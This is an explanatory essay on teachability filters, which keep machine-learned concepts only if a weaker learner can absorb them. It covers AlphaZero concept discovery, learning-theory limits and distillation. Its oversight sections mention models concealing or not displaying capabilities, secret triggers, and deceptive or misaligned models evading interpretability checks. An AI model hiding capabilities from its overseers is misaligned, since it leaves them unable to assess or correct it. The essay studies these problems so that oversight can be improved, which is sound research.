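# Learnability by a weaker learner as a filter on which machine knowledge to surface

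## Choosing machine knowledge by whether a weaker learner can absorb it

Some AI systems now outperform every person at their task. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside such systems, have mostly tried to explain them or find their faults. A smaller group searches strong systems for knowledge that people lack and then tries to teach it. The search turns up far more than anyone can study, so these researchers need a rule for choosing. One such rule, the teachability filter, keeps a piece of machine knowledge only if a weaker learner, such as an earlier version of the system, a smaller model or a person, gets better at using it after a lesson.

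The main worked example comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts in AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They kept the concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn and that seemed new to people, and taught some of them to four grandmasters.

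Large networks do too many calculations for a person to trace by hand. Schut's Oxford thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025), estimates that a person doing one arithmetic operation per second would need hundreds of years to follow a single pass through a language model with 7 billion parameters. Researchers therefore extract candidate concepts automatically. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's tangled internal signals from simpler parts (*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, 2026). Automatic methods produce many candidates of mixed quality. Schut and colleagues, who used a different extraction method, report that "some or many" of their candidates were either already familiar or fitted only a single chess position.

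### What machines know and people do not

The usual picture of the problem is two overlapping circles. The researcher Been Kim introduced it around the time of her keynote talk *Beyond interpretability*, which called for a language in which people could learn from AI. Circle H represents what people know, meaning their concepts and the abilities that rest on them, and circle M represents the same for machines. The overlap, M∩H, is what both know. H−M is what only people know, and M−H is what only machines know, or machine-unique knowledge.

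Schut and colleagues count both new ways of reasoning over familiar knowledge and knowledge that people do not possess at all as superhuman knowledge, which belongs in M−H. They exclude anything a machine does better only because it has more computing power.

Their example is move 37 in the second game of the March 2016 match between AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, and Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. AlphaGo won the match four games to one. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that the move looked so odd that professional commentators at first took it for a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. Dean (2026) explains in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that this estimate came from one of AlphaGo's networks, which had learned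 to predict the moves of strong human players from about 30 million examples.

Move 37 is a vivid but slightly awkward example, because a move can be very rare in human play and still be within human reach. In the fourth game, Lee won with move 78, which Google gave the same odds of 1 in 10,000. As Dean describes it, AlphaGo used one network that imitated human play to suggest moves, a second network to estimate the chance of winning from the resulting positions, and a search to look ahead through the possibilities. Since the imitation network rated move 37 so low, AlphaGo presumably chose it mainly because of the second network and the search. We can't tell from the move alone how much of their contribution was knowledge and how much was computing power.

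The commentators' reaction shows that a filter based on the weaker player's opinion would have rejected move 37. A teachability filter instead tests whether the weaker player plays better after studying such moves.

### How a teachability filter works

At each layer, a neural network turns its input into a long list of numbers, the activations. This list is a point in a space with one dimension for each number. The most common assumption is that a concept is a direction in that space, and that the further the activations lie along the direction, the more strongly the concept is present. If v is the direction and z the list of activations, the inner product v·z measures that strength. A good deal of evidence supports the assumption, but Schut and colleagues acknowledge that they may overlook concepts that do not take this linear form. Such a concept never becomes a candidate, so it would be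 missing even from the rejected set, the candidates that the filter discards.

The student is often a checkpoint, a saved copy of a network's parameters from some point in its training. An early checkpoint is convenient because it is the same kind of network as the teacher but less skilled. The student usually learns through a form of distillation, training to reproduce the teacher's outputs. In chess, this means matching the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible move.

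With those pieces in hand, the filter has four steps:

1. Collect examples that show the concept at work, and set some of them aside.
2. Find a student that lacks the concept but knows the subject well enough to follow a lesson.
3. Teach the student with the remaining examples, within a fixed budget.
4. Test the student on the examples set aside, and keep the concept if the student has improved enough.

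A concept's teachability is the improvement measured in the fourth step, the student's score after the lesson minus its score before. Testing on unseen examples guards against memorisation. Almost any instruction from a much stronger teacher will help a student somewhat, so a second safeguard is to compare the improvement with that from a control lesson made of random material, as Schut and colleagues did.

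The score depends on more than the concept, so a different student, better examples or a longer budget could turn a failure into a pass. This is easy to overlook because Schut and colleagues build transfer into their definition of a concept. They define it as a "unit of knowledge" that is concise and helps to solve a task, and they treat successful transfer to another agent as evidence that a candidate qualifies. For instance, someone who grasps what a beak is can use that knowledge to identify birds. The definition is sensible for teaching, but read strictly, it excludes any concept that the machine has and nobody else can learn.

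The same circularity limits what we can conclude from the concepts that passed the filter. The first version of *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) described AlphaZero's chess knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp". But the concepts shown to the grandmasters had already passed a learnability test. The grandmasters' success in learning them is evidence that humans can grasp some machine-unique knowledge, but it is little evidence about the knowledge the filter removed. The abstract of the 2025 version uses the more careful phrase "novel yet teachable concepts".

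### Learning, supervising and checking

Research on weak and strong models covers several relations between them, and a result about one can easily pass for a result about another.

In a teachability filter, the weak party learns from the strong one. The strong model supplies the training signal, the weak model's parameters change, and success depends on what the weak model can then do on its own. Ordinary distillation into a smaller model is one example, and a grandmaster learning from AlphaZero is another.

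Weak-to-strong training reverses this arrangement. The weak party supervises by producing labels or ratings, and the strong model trains on them. Researchers want to know whether the strong model ends up better than its supervisor. The supervisor need not learn anything. If the method works, it can draw out an ability that the weak party does not have and may never acquire.

The weak party may instead just read or check the strong one's work. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, study this for reasoning traces, the text that some language models write before they answer. They give a weaker model the first part of a trace and test whether it can finish the problem correctly. The weaker model is not trained in the process, so without the trace it is no better than before.

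These relations are connected. Roytburg and colleagues point out that readable traces should help both weaker models that monitor stronger ones and smaller models that learn from them. But success at one does not guarantee success at another. Someone may follow every line of a proof and be unable to find the next one. Conversely, a small network may learn to copy AlphaZero's moves in a certain kind of position without explaining why the moves are good. Schut and colleagues note that their method supplies no written description of the concepts it finds, so a concept can pass the filter and still be hard for people to understand.

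### Why a candidate fails

A candidate can end up in the rejected set for any of these reasons:

- **The student already knows it.** There is then nothing to gain from the lesson. This can account for a great many rejections: in the AlphaZero work, the search for a student that lacked the concept removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- **It is noise.** Networks are expressive enough to encode features by chance, as Schut observes, and they may never use those features in a decision.
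- **It applies to one case only.** A direction that fits a single chess position gives the student nothing to carry over to the next.
- **It is beyond this student.** The student may be too small, or may lack some other concept on which this one depends. Schut and colleagues borrow an idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who described a zone of tasks that a learner cannot yet manage alone but can manage with help. They chose grandmasters because machine-unique chess knowledge might fall within the zone of the very best players. It would presumably fall outside most other people's.
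- **It was badly taught.** The examples may be too few or poorly chosen, or the time too short. Schut and colleagues gave their grandmasters a fixed amount of time, and think it plausible that unlimited study would have yielded deeper insights.

The filter loses real knowledge only when a concept is too hard for the student or is taught badly. It is meant to discard noise, and the student doesn't need to be taught concepts it already has. This assumes that the student is a fair stand-in for people. A student chess network could already know something that no person knows, and the filter would then discard that knowledge even though it is new to people.

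Several of these failures produce the same result, in which the student takes the lesson and its score barely changes. Testing the student before the lesson will show whether it already knows the concept. To detect noise, researchers can strengthen the direction inside the strong network and see whether the network's behaviour changes. This check needs no student, and Schut applied it to known chess concepts. If the behaviour does change, researchers can try again with a more capable student or a better lesson. A pass or fail result does not distinguish these causes, so a rejection rate alone does not show how much knowledge the filter has lost.

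### Teaching people and overseeing machines

Schut and colleagues built their filter to teach people. People might also use such a filter for oversight, to find out what a machine can do so that they can control it or decide whether to deploy it. Schut argues that an explanation used to discover new knowledge should be true of the subject, though it may depart somewhat from the model's internal workings. An explanation used for safety has to be faithful to the model, because the aim is to find the model's real behaviour.

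Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, make a similar distinction. They propose that language models should explain themselves in conversation, adapting to what the user knows as a good tutor would, and recommend this for teaching people superhuman concepts. They also warn that it may sacrifice completeness and miss important behaviours of deceptive or misaligned models, and they think directly inspecting a model's internals may suit high-stakes safety work better. Their warning is about conversation, but the reason for it seems to apply to teachability filters too, since both methods tailor what people see to what the learner can absorb.

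In teaching, a false rejection of a real and useful concept does little harm, because the grandmaster can study another one. A false acceptance is worse because it wastes the grandmaster's scarce time, so a strict filter makes sense. In oversight, a false rejection is the more serious error. An overseer who sees only the concepts that passed the filter may mistake them for a complete list of what the machine can do, and even one missing concept could be important.

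It is useful for overseers to know that a machine has an ability even if nobody can learn it, because people can act on an ability without mastering it. For example, they can measure that a chess program beats them and restrict where it plays without understanding any of its plans. There is still some case for the filter here, since overseers have limited attention and a concept that nobody can learn may seem of little use to them.

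### What overseers most need to see

The worry is that the filter hides the capabilities that overseers most need to see. "The capabilities that overseers most need to see" could mean at least three things, and the filter affects each differently.

A filter based on learnability could let dangerous capabilities through, because a harmful skill may be quite easy to teach. There is no reason to expect the filter to be biased against dangerous capabilities in general, unless they also tend to be hard to learn.

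It could mean capabilities that the weaker party lacks, which raises the worry most directly. The filter first selects concepts that the student does not have, as an overseer would want, and then drops those that the student cannot learn within the budget. If difficulty grows with the distance between student and teacher, the filter will favour knowledge just past the student's current limit and lose the knowledge furthest beyond it.

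Or it could mean capabilities that the model does not display, either because nothing has prompted them or because the model is concealing them. The filter needs examples of the concept in use. Schut and colleagues, for instance, derived their concepts from the plans that AlphaZero preferred over the alternatives in its own search. An ability that does not affect the model's choices would supply no examples, so the filter would miss it before any teaching began. A dormant ability could also look much like noise, since the network encodes both without appearing to use either.

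An experiment could test the worry. Researchers would start with capabilities already confirmed by some other means, to exclude noise and one-off patterns. Using one of these meanings, they would mark in advance the capabilities that overseers need to see. They would then run the filter with a stated student, lesson and budget, and check whether it rejects the marked capabilities more often than the others. They would also check whether any difference remains when the student gets better lessons and more time.

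## Theory: what a limited learner can and cannot learn

Whether a teachability filter hides important capabilities depends partly on what makes a concept hard for a student to learn. Learning theorists have studied several sources of difficulty, mostly separately, and some are much easier to fix than others.

### Learning from random examples

The standard definition of learnability, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, applies to whole classes of concepts, where a concept is a rule that sorts inputs into positive and negative. The learner sees random examples of each kind and produces its own rule. The tolerable error ε and the tolerable risk of failure δ are small numbers fixed in advance. The learner succeeds if, with probability greater than 1 − δ, its rule misclassifies less than a fraction ε of the positive examples and less than a fraction ε of the negative ones. A class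 is learnable if one procedure succeeds for every concept in the class and every distribution of examples. It is efficiently learnable if the procedure's running time grows no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem.

The test examples come from the same distribution as the lesson, so the learner can ignore very rare cases and still do well on the test. A teachability filter also misses failures on rare cases if its held-out examples come from the same source as its lesson.

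Some concepts are easy to compute but apparently impossible to learn efficiently in this sense. Kearns and Valiant's *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994) gives examples from cryptography. Suppose Alice publishes a program f that encrypts messages, and keeps secret the information, called a trapdoor, that lets her decrypt them. An eavesdropper, Eve, can pick any message x and compute f(x), which gives her an example of decryption with f(x) as the question and x as the answer. She can make as many of these examples as she likes. Efficiently learning to decrypt from them would break the code, so if the code is secure, nobody can do it, even though Alice can decrypt with a short program.

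A toy version of the RSA code shows how little Alice needs to know. She multiplies the primes 3 and 11 and publishes the result, 33. To encrypt a number, anyone can cube it and keep the remainder after dividing by 33, so 2 becomes 8 and 5 becomes 26. Alice decrypts by raising the encrypted number to the seventh power and again keeping the remainder, and she can work out the 7 because she knows the two primes. Eve could list all 33 cases here, but not when the published number has many hundreds of digits. For numbers that large, no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover the messages in polynomial time.

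Kearns and Valiant then showed the same difficulty for much simpler classes of concept: Boolean formulae, finite automata (machines that read an input one symbol at a time and have a limited number of internal states) and threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers, which resemble simple neural networks. An efficient learner for any of these classes could break RSA, even if it did only slightly better than guessing. This holds whatever form the learner's answer takes, whereas many earlier hardness results applied only to learners that had to use a set format, and some of those difficulties disappeared once the learner could use another. Angluin and Kharitonov showed in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* that, under the same assumptions, letting the learner choose its own examples does not help either, at least for Boolean formulae and threshold circuits.

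Eve is a useful extreme case for oversight because she cannot learn to decrypt from examples but can easily test whether a machine can decrypt. She encrypts a few messages of her own, gives the machine the encrypted versions and compares its answers with the originals. A capability can therefore be easy to detect even when no efficient student could learn it from examples. Eve could decrypt at once if Alice told her the number 7, so the obstacle is that she is taught only through examples.

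### Whether the cryptographic assumptions still hold

An efficient learner could decrypt RSA, factor Blum integers and recognise quadratic residues, three problems that Kearns and Valiant assume to be intractable. A Blum integer is the product of two primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, such as 33 (3 × 11). A quadratic residue is a number that is a perfect square in arithmetic with remainders. The result holds if any one of the three problems is intractable, but an efficient way to factor large numbers would solve them all. Large quantum computers could factor efficiently, so the assumptions apply only to ordinary computers.

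A joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) may bear on them. On December 5, the companies reported that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm, but said the weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics.

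*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects reactions from outsiders, who have had to guess at the rest. Matthew Prince of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, told people to assume that the problem concerned anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another widely used family of codes. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the US National Security Agency's advice that common elliptic-curve codes are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, while RSA might still serve for a time. Elliptic curves are not among the three assumptions, so the learning results may be unaffected if Valsorda is right, but the public evidence doesn't settle whether he is.

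CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, describes a new attack on some problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The attack needs a large quantum computer, and Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary ones. It has limited relevance here because lattices are mainly a fallback if RSA is broken. Kearns and Valiant also give a general method for deriving hard learning problems from any trapdoor function, so theorists could then try to rebuild the argument on lattices.

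Even a serious attack on RSA might not undermine the theorem. Attackers only need to break keys of the sizes in use today, whereas refuting the assumption requires a method whose running time grows at most polynomially with key length. Even if all three assumptions failed, Boolean formulae might still be hard to learn, though this particular argument would no longer show it.

### What these theorems leave open about trained networks

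A class of concepts counts as hard if every efficient learner fails on some concept in it, under some distribution of examples, as the problems grow. This worst-case standard does not determine which concepts in a particular trained network are hard, or whether any are. It also does not set a limit for a student and a lesson of fixed size.

Few of a network's concepts are likely to be hard to learn in the cryptographic sense, because the network itself learned them. If AlphaZero picked up a concept by playing against itself, then at least one feasible training procedure can find that concept, given enough games and a large enough network. A cryptographic barrier would be more plausible if a system had obtained something like Alice's key, perhaps from a document in its training data. For most concepts, the practical question is how much smaller the student and the lesson are than the network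 and training that produced the concept, which worst-case theorems do little to answer.

### Learning from chosen examples

Random examples are an inefficient way to teach. In *On the Complexity of Teaching* (1995), Goldman and Kearns asked how few examples a helpful teacher needs. The teaching dimension of a concept is the size of the smallest set of labelled examples that rules out every other concept in the class. The teaching dimension of the class is the largest teaching dimension of any concept in it.

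Suppose the learner knows that the concept has the form "at least t", for some whole number t from 1 to 1,000, and the teacher has 700 in mind. The teacher can identify t with two examples, by showing that 699 is out and 700 is in. A learner that picked its own numbers could find t in about ten questions by halving the range each time. A learner given random numbers would need about 1,500 draws on average to see both 699 and 700.

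In other classes, some concepts take many more examples to teach than others. Suppose at most one of 1,000 inputs sets off an alarm. A teacher needs only one example to show that input 417 sets it off, but needs all 1,000 to show that nothing does. Similarly, people who have found a secret trigger in a machine could explain it quickly, but showing that a machine has no trigger would take far longer.

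Teaching dimension counts the examples a learner needs, but not the work of drawing conclusions from them. Alice's secret is trivial by this measure, because her published program determines how to decrypt every message, and a learner with unlimited time could work that out without any examples. A low teaching dimension therefore doesn't guarantee that a real student will pass a teachability filter.

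Real students also make mistakes when they check an idea against an example. *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo, 2026) adds these mistakes to the theory. For each concept c and example x, it defines an error rate γ(c, x), the probability that the learner misjudges whether c applies to x. Suppose the teacher wants to convey "ends in 7", and the learner is also considering "is prime". The number 27 ends in 7 and is not prime, so it should rule out "is prime". But if the learner mistakes 27 for a prime 10% of the time, the example fails that often. The teacher could instead show that 13, an easily recognised prime, does not fit the concept. If the learner misjudges 13 only 1% of the time, this is the better example, though a perfect reasoner would learn just as much from either.

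With such a learner, no lesson is certain to work. Telle and colleagues count a lesson as successful if, with probability at least p, the learner settles on a concept that agrees with the target in at least a share q of cases. They distinguish between a learner that only has to identify a good enough concept, which someone reliable will then apply, and one that also has to apply the concept itself, with its errors counted. A teachability filter tests the second ability because it scores the student's own answers, so a student that found the right concept but often misapplied it could fail.

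Telle and colleagues tried the idea on GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, with its reasoning set to the minimum. They first measured how often it misjudged whether 5, 7, 11, 13 or 17 divides each number up to 1,000. Then they gave it numbers divisible by exactly one of the five and asked which one. The model was wrong less than 10% of the time, and often never, on numbers that had caused few errors in the first task, but often wrong more than half the time on numbers that had caused many. Some connection was almost inevitable because the two tasks are so alike, but a weaker connection remained when each lesson combined two numbers and required more inference. The best lesson therefore depends on the learner, and a concept may fail the filter because the researchers chose examples that suited a better reasoner.

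### Missing prerequisites

No choice of examples will help a student who can't make sense of them. *A Mathematical Theory of Understanding* (Taşkesen, 2026) describes a learner by the concepts it starts with and a set of rules for which concepts make others learnable. If the learner lacks the prerequisites for a lesson, the lesson is noise to it.

One of Taşkesen's learners starts with counting, which lets it learn addition. After addition it can learn spatial arrays, which are objects laid out in rows and columns, and it needs both addition and arrays to learn multiplication. In this model, a teacher is certain to reach multiplication with three lessons but has no chance with two. A filter with too small a teaching budget would therefore give the same score of zero to a concept that was one lesson short and to one the student could never learn.

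Testing candidates separately also causes a problem in this model. Given a single lesson on each concept, the counting learner passes addition but fails arrays and multiplication. If researchers let it keep what it has learned and run the filter again, it passes arrays, and on the third run it passes multiplication. So a filter that runs once keeps only knowledge that is one step beyond what the learner already has. Repeated runs could reach much more advanced knowledge, provided the intermediate concepts are among the candidates.

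Another of Taşkesen's learners also starts with counting but needs arrays before addition. Neither learner can finish the other's three-lesson course. The shortest course that works for both has four lessons: addition, arrays, addition again and multiplication. Taşkesen proves that with many kinds of learner, a common course can be slower than individual teaching by a factor proportional to the number of kinds. When a network stands in for a person, such as a grandmaster, the two may need their lessons in different orders, so the network's success or failure is weak evidence of how the person would do.

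### Information that a student can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues, in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), measure how much a limited predictor can get out of some data. Let V be the family of predictors available to the student, X the data and Y the thing to predict. The usable information is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

Here H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average surprise that any predictor in V can achieve when it sees X, where surprise is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to the true answer. H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest average surprise without seeing X. The difference measures, in bits, how much X helps this family of predictors predict Y.

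Suppose two independent fair coin flips, A and B, are each recorded as 0 or 1, and Y is their XOR, which is 1 if the flips differ and 0 if they match. Without seeing the flips, the best prediction of Y is 50:50, with a surprise of 1 bit. An unrestricted predictor that sees both flips is always right, so its surprise falls to 0 and the flips give it 1 bit of usable information about Y. A linear predictor can only add up weighted inputs and turn the total into a probability. No choice of weights separates the two matching cases from the two differing ones, and its best prediction is still 50:50, so the flips give it 0 bits of usable information.

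If the linear predictor also receives the product AB as an input, the usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit, because XOR equals A + B − 2AB, a weighted sum of the inputs. An unrestricted predictor gains nothing from the product, since it can already compute AB from A and B. In Shannon's classical theory of information, such processing can never add information, but it does add usable information for the linear predictor, much as supplying a missing prerequisite would for a student. A student may therefore fail only because nobody has put the knowledge in a form it can use.

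Usable information is an upper bound on what the student can gain, because it assumes that the student finds the best predictor in its family, which training may not achieve. It is also hard to apply when the student is a person, because nobody knows how to write down the family of predictors available to a grandmaster.

### The limited student as a projection

The linear case can also be described geometrically, with the teacher and student as points whose coordinates are their parameters. If the teacher differs from the student by the vector (3, 4), the squared distance between them is 3² + 4² = 25. A student that can move only along the first axis gets closest by moving 3 units, which reduces the squared distance to 16, a drop of 9/25, or 36%. This movement is the projection of the difference vector onto the directions in which the student can move.

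Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, use this picture to explain why small language models may fail to benefit from examples that are unlike their own output. Their theory concerns simple linear classifiers trained on a teacher's probabilities. Let w₀ be the student's starting parameters and w\* the teacher's. For a student with no limit on its capacity, training ends at

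ŵ = w₀ + P_X(w\* − w₀),

where P_X is the projection onto the directions that the training inputs cover. The student never learns whatever part of the gap the lesson leaves uncovered. An unrestricted student that sees only inputs along the first axis will also close 36% of the squared distance in the example above. A limited student and a limited lesson can thus produce exactly the same result.

For a limited student, Dang and colleagues replace P_X with the projection onto a smaller space. They take the directions covered by the data and keep only the parts that lie in the student's feasible subspace, the set of parameters it can reach. The student therefore learns the parts of the lesson that it can represent.

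This second formula does not hold in general. The proof treats the teacher's labels as if they came only from the part of each input that the student can use, but they come from the whole input. Suppose that the student starts at (0, 0) and can change only its first parameter, the teacher is at (3, 4), and the only training input is (1, 1). The teacher's score for this input is 3 + 4 = 7, so the student moves to (7, 0) to match it, whereas the formula predicts (3, 0). The student now matches the teacher on the training input, but its squared distance from the teacher has grown from 25 to 32. The formula is correct if every input lies either within the student's subspace or at right angles to it.

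This failure shows that a concept can pass a teachability filter even though the student has learned something else. The student used something it could represent as a stand-in for something it couldn't, and this worked because the two always occurred together. Held-out inputs such as (2, 2) would not reveal the problem, but an input such as (1, 0) would, because the student's score is 7 and the teacher's is 3.

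### Why a better teacher can produce a worse student

Experimenters have often found that a student learns less from a stronger teacher, an effect called the capacity gap, which projection alone does not explain. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, explain it with a model from kernel regression, in which learners approximate a target function with a weighted sum of simpler functions. The teacher can use the first m of these functions and the student the first n. Each also has a limit on the size of its weighted sum, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients. The student is trained to match the teacher, without access to the target.

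Suppose the target has coefficients 3 and 4 on two blocks, and the student can use only the first. Teacher and student each have a size limit of 3. A weak teacher that also uses only the first block learns (3, 0). The student copies the 3, and its error relative to the target is 4. A stronger teacher can use both blocks, but the full target has size 5, so the teacher scales both coefficients by 3/5 to meet the limit and learns (1.8, 2.4). Its error is 2, compared with 4 for the weak teacher. But the student can copy only the first coefficient, which is now 1.8, so its error rises to about 4.18. Starting from zero, the student closes 36% of the squared distance to the target with the weak teacher and about 30% with the strong one.

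The strong teacher has put part of its limited size into a block that the student can't use. Busbridge and colleagues prove that, in general, as the teacher gains blocks, the student's error falls or stays level until the teacher has as many blocks as the student. Beyond that point, the error never falls, and it rises once the teacher's coefficients on the shared blocks have shrunk below what the student could match.

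The explanation depends on the teacher's limit. With a limit of 5, the strong teacher would learn (3, 4) exactly, and the student would do as well as with the weak teacher. In this model, a capacity gap arises only if the teacher gives up some accuracy on what the student can learn to learn what the student can't. A strong chess program may not have to give up that accuracy.

Busbridge and colleagues also produced the effect in small neural networks. The input was a row of eight digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and a pointer to one of them. If the digit there was 0, the answer was that same position, which is easy. Otherwise the network had to find another position with the same digit. As they made the teacher stronger, either by widening its layers or by training it on more data, a medium-sized student improved at first and then got worse. The effect appeared only when the task mixed easy cases with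 hard ones. For a teachability filter, this suggests that the strongest available system may not be the best teacher, and that a weaker one might convey a concept that the strongest fails to convey.

### When selection turns into hiding

All these difficulties shrink the set of concepts that pass the filter. They may also distort it, so that overseers see too few of the concepts that matter most to them. To illustrate the difference with hypothetical numbers, suppose that a search finds 1,000 real concepts, of which 100 matter for safety.

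| Student learns, of the 100 safety concepts | Student learns, of the 900 others | Concepts kept | Safety share of those kept | Safety concepts lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 550 | 1.8% | 90 |
| 60% | 60% | 600 | 10% | 40 |
| 90% | 60% | 630 | 14.3% | 10 |

In the first case, the filter systematically hides safety concepts, and their share falls from 10% of the original list to 1.8% of what overseers see. In the second, the student loses 40% of safety concepts and 40% of the others, so the share stays at 10%. In the third, the filter raises the share of safety concepts.

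In general, if the student learns a fraction p of the safety concepts and a fraction q of the others, the filter multiplies the odds that a concept is a safety concept by p/q. In the first case, the multiplier is 1/6, so the odds fall from 1:9 to 1:54. If p equals q, the odds stay the same, however strict the filter is. Even then, the concepts that pass the filter are a poor inventory of what a machine can do, since an overseer in the second case is still missing 40 safety concepts.

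Bias would show up in a random sample of the rejected set. In the first case, 90 of the 450 rejected concepts (20%) matter for safety, twice the share in the original list. In the second case, 10% do, the same as in the original list.

The filter therefore hides important concepts systematically only if they tend to be harder for the student to learn. None of the formal accounts includes importance. They give some reason to expect this tendency when important concepts rest on long chains of prerequisites or need computations the student can't represent, but none when an important concept is as simple as a single trigger. How often each case occurs is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on the student, the teacher and the lesson.

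## The AlphaZero experiment: concepts kept only if a weaker network learns them

The AlphaZero experiment shows how much a teachability filter can remove. Of every 1,000 candidate concepts, about 17 passed both the teachability test and a later novelty test. It is hard to tell what the other 983 were. The candidates themselves covered only part of what AlphaZero had learned.

### Where the candidates came from

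AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a chess position and outputs a policy, which gives a probability to each possible move, and a value, which estimates the result of the game. The search uses these to explore continuations and pick a line of play. Schut and colleagues wanted concepts that help explain the chosen line, so they drew on both the network and the search.

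In their 2023 preprint, Schut and colleagues looked for candidate concepts only in positions where the last part of AlphaZero's training had changed its choice of move. They generated 1,308 games from varied openings and compared the final network with a checkpoint from step 512,000 of its training, which was 75 points weaker on Elo, the standard rating scale for chess. Under the usual Elo formula, a player with a 75-point advantage scores about 61% of the available points (the preprint gives 68%). The two networks preferred different moves in 3,974 positions, about three per game.

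This restriction favours knowledge that took AlphaZero a long time to learn. But a checkpoint only 75 points below the final version was presumably already much stronger than any person. Superhuman knowledge that led both versions to the same move could not produce a candidate.

The researchers also chose which layers of the network to search by comparing its activations on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with its activations on positions from grandmasters' games. They measured the rank of each set of activations, which is the number of independent directions needed to describe the whole set. They searched two layers where AlphaZero's games had the higher rank. At layer 19, the last layer of the network's main body, the ranks were 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. At layer 23, which helps to produce the policy, they were 6,771 and 6,544. The raw positions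 showed no such gap (728 for AlphaZero and 730 for people), so Schut and colleagues concluded that the difference arose inside the network.

They take the ranks as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain concepts missing from human games. The ranks do imply that at least 412 independent directions appear in AlphaZero's sample and not in the human one. But a direction need not be a concept, and the human rank is based on how AlphaZero's network responds to positions from human games, so it may well miss ideas that grandmasters understand but that rarely come up in their games.

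### Turning a preferred line into a vector

In each position, the search provides a chosen line and several inferior ones. Schut and colleagues assume that AlphaZero prefers the chosen line because of some concept, and they look for a direction in the activations that separates the chosen line from the others. To avoid near-ties, they use an inferior line only if its value is at least 0.20 lower than the chosen line's, its search visit count is at least 10% lower, or both.

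They then solved this problem for each concept:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ,ⱼ for every t ≤ T and j ≤ T̃.

v is the concept vector, z⁺ₜ is the list of activations at depth t in the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ,ⱼ is the list at the same depth in an inferior line that branches off at step j. T is the length of the line, 5 or 10 moves, and T̃ is the last step at which an inferior line can branch off. The inequality means the concept is at least as strong in the chosen line as in the inferior ones. The inequality is reversed for plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. The norm ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in v. Minimising it pushes most entries to zero, so the concept depends on only a few activations.

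A vector of zeros satisfies the inequalities as printed and has the smallest norm, so the calculation must include another condition, such as a minimum gap between the two sides. Suppose the gap must be at least 1 and the network has only three activations. In one comparison, the chosen line's activations minus the inferior line's are (0, 2, −3), and the smallest vector that produces the gap is (0, 0, −1/3). In a second comparison, the difference is (1, 2, 1), and the same vector gives −1/3, which favours the wrong line. The smallest vector that works for both is (0, 1/2, 0). Schut and colleagues contrast each chosen line with several inferior ones because extra comparisons can rule out a direction that fitted one pair of lines by accident.

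Even so, layers 19 and 23 each have 16,384 activations, and one position supplies at most a few dozen inequalities, so some direction will nearly always satisfy them, whether or not it means anything. This helps explain why many candidates applied to only one position. A vector could also just track how good a position is for the player, since the chosen lines lead to positions that AlphaZero rates higher. The inequalities do not rule this out, so the later tests have to.

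Schut and colleagues checked the method on known concepts, using labelled examples. They report that the resulting vectors at layer 19 satisfied the inequalities on 99% of unseen cases for the presence of particular pieces, 92% for themes from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of chess puzzles, and 76% for concepts from the evaluation code of the chess program Stockfish. A random direction would satisfy them about 50% of the time. For the pieces, as few as 10 examples were often enough. The method can therefore recover familiar concepts from examples sorted in advance, but nobody had sorted examples for the new candidate concepts.

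The search overlooks concepts that are not linear, and it may miss a concept spread thinly over thousands of activations, because the norm favours sparse vectors. It also looks for only one concept per plan, although Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a plan may involve several.

### Finding positions to teach from

A vector of 16,384 numbers can't serve as a lesson, so Schut and colleagues looked for prototypes, which are positions that illustrate the concept. They ran AlphaZero's search on other positions from its games (30,000, according to the preprint) and kept those where the chosen line again scored higher on the vector than an inferior line at every step.

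In one prototype position, White's queen and rooks are massed against Black's exposed king. Most players would capture a pawn with the rook and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to the back rank so that White can regroup on the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept, roughly, as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board.

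A meaningless vector can also have prototypes. If each comparison were an independent coin flip, such a vector would favour the chosen line at all five steps in 1 position out of 32, or more than 900 of the 30,000. To check whether the prototypes have something in common, the experiment trains a student on some of them and tests it on the others.

### Choosing a student that lacks the concept

The students were earlier checkpoints of AlphaZero. To estimate whether a checkpoint had already learned a concept, Schut and colleagues measured its top-1 overlap with the final network, which is the fraction of the concept's prototypes on which both ranked the same move first. They chose the latest checkpoint whose overlap was below 0.2.

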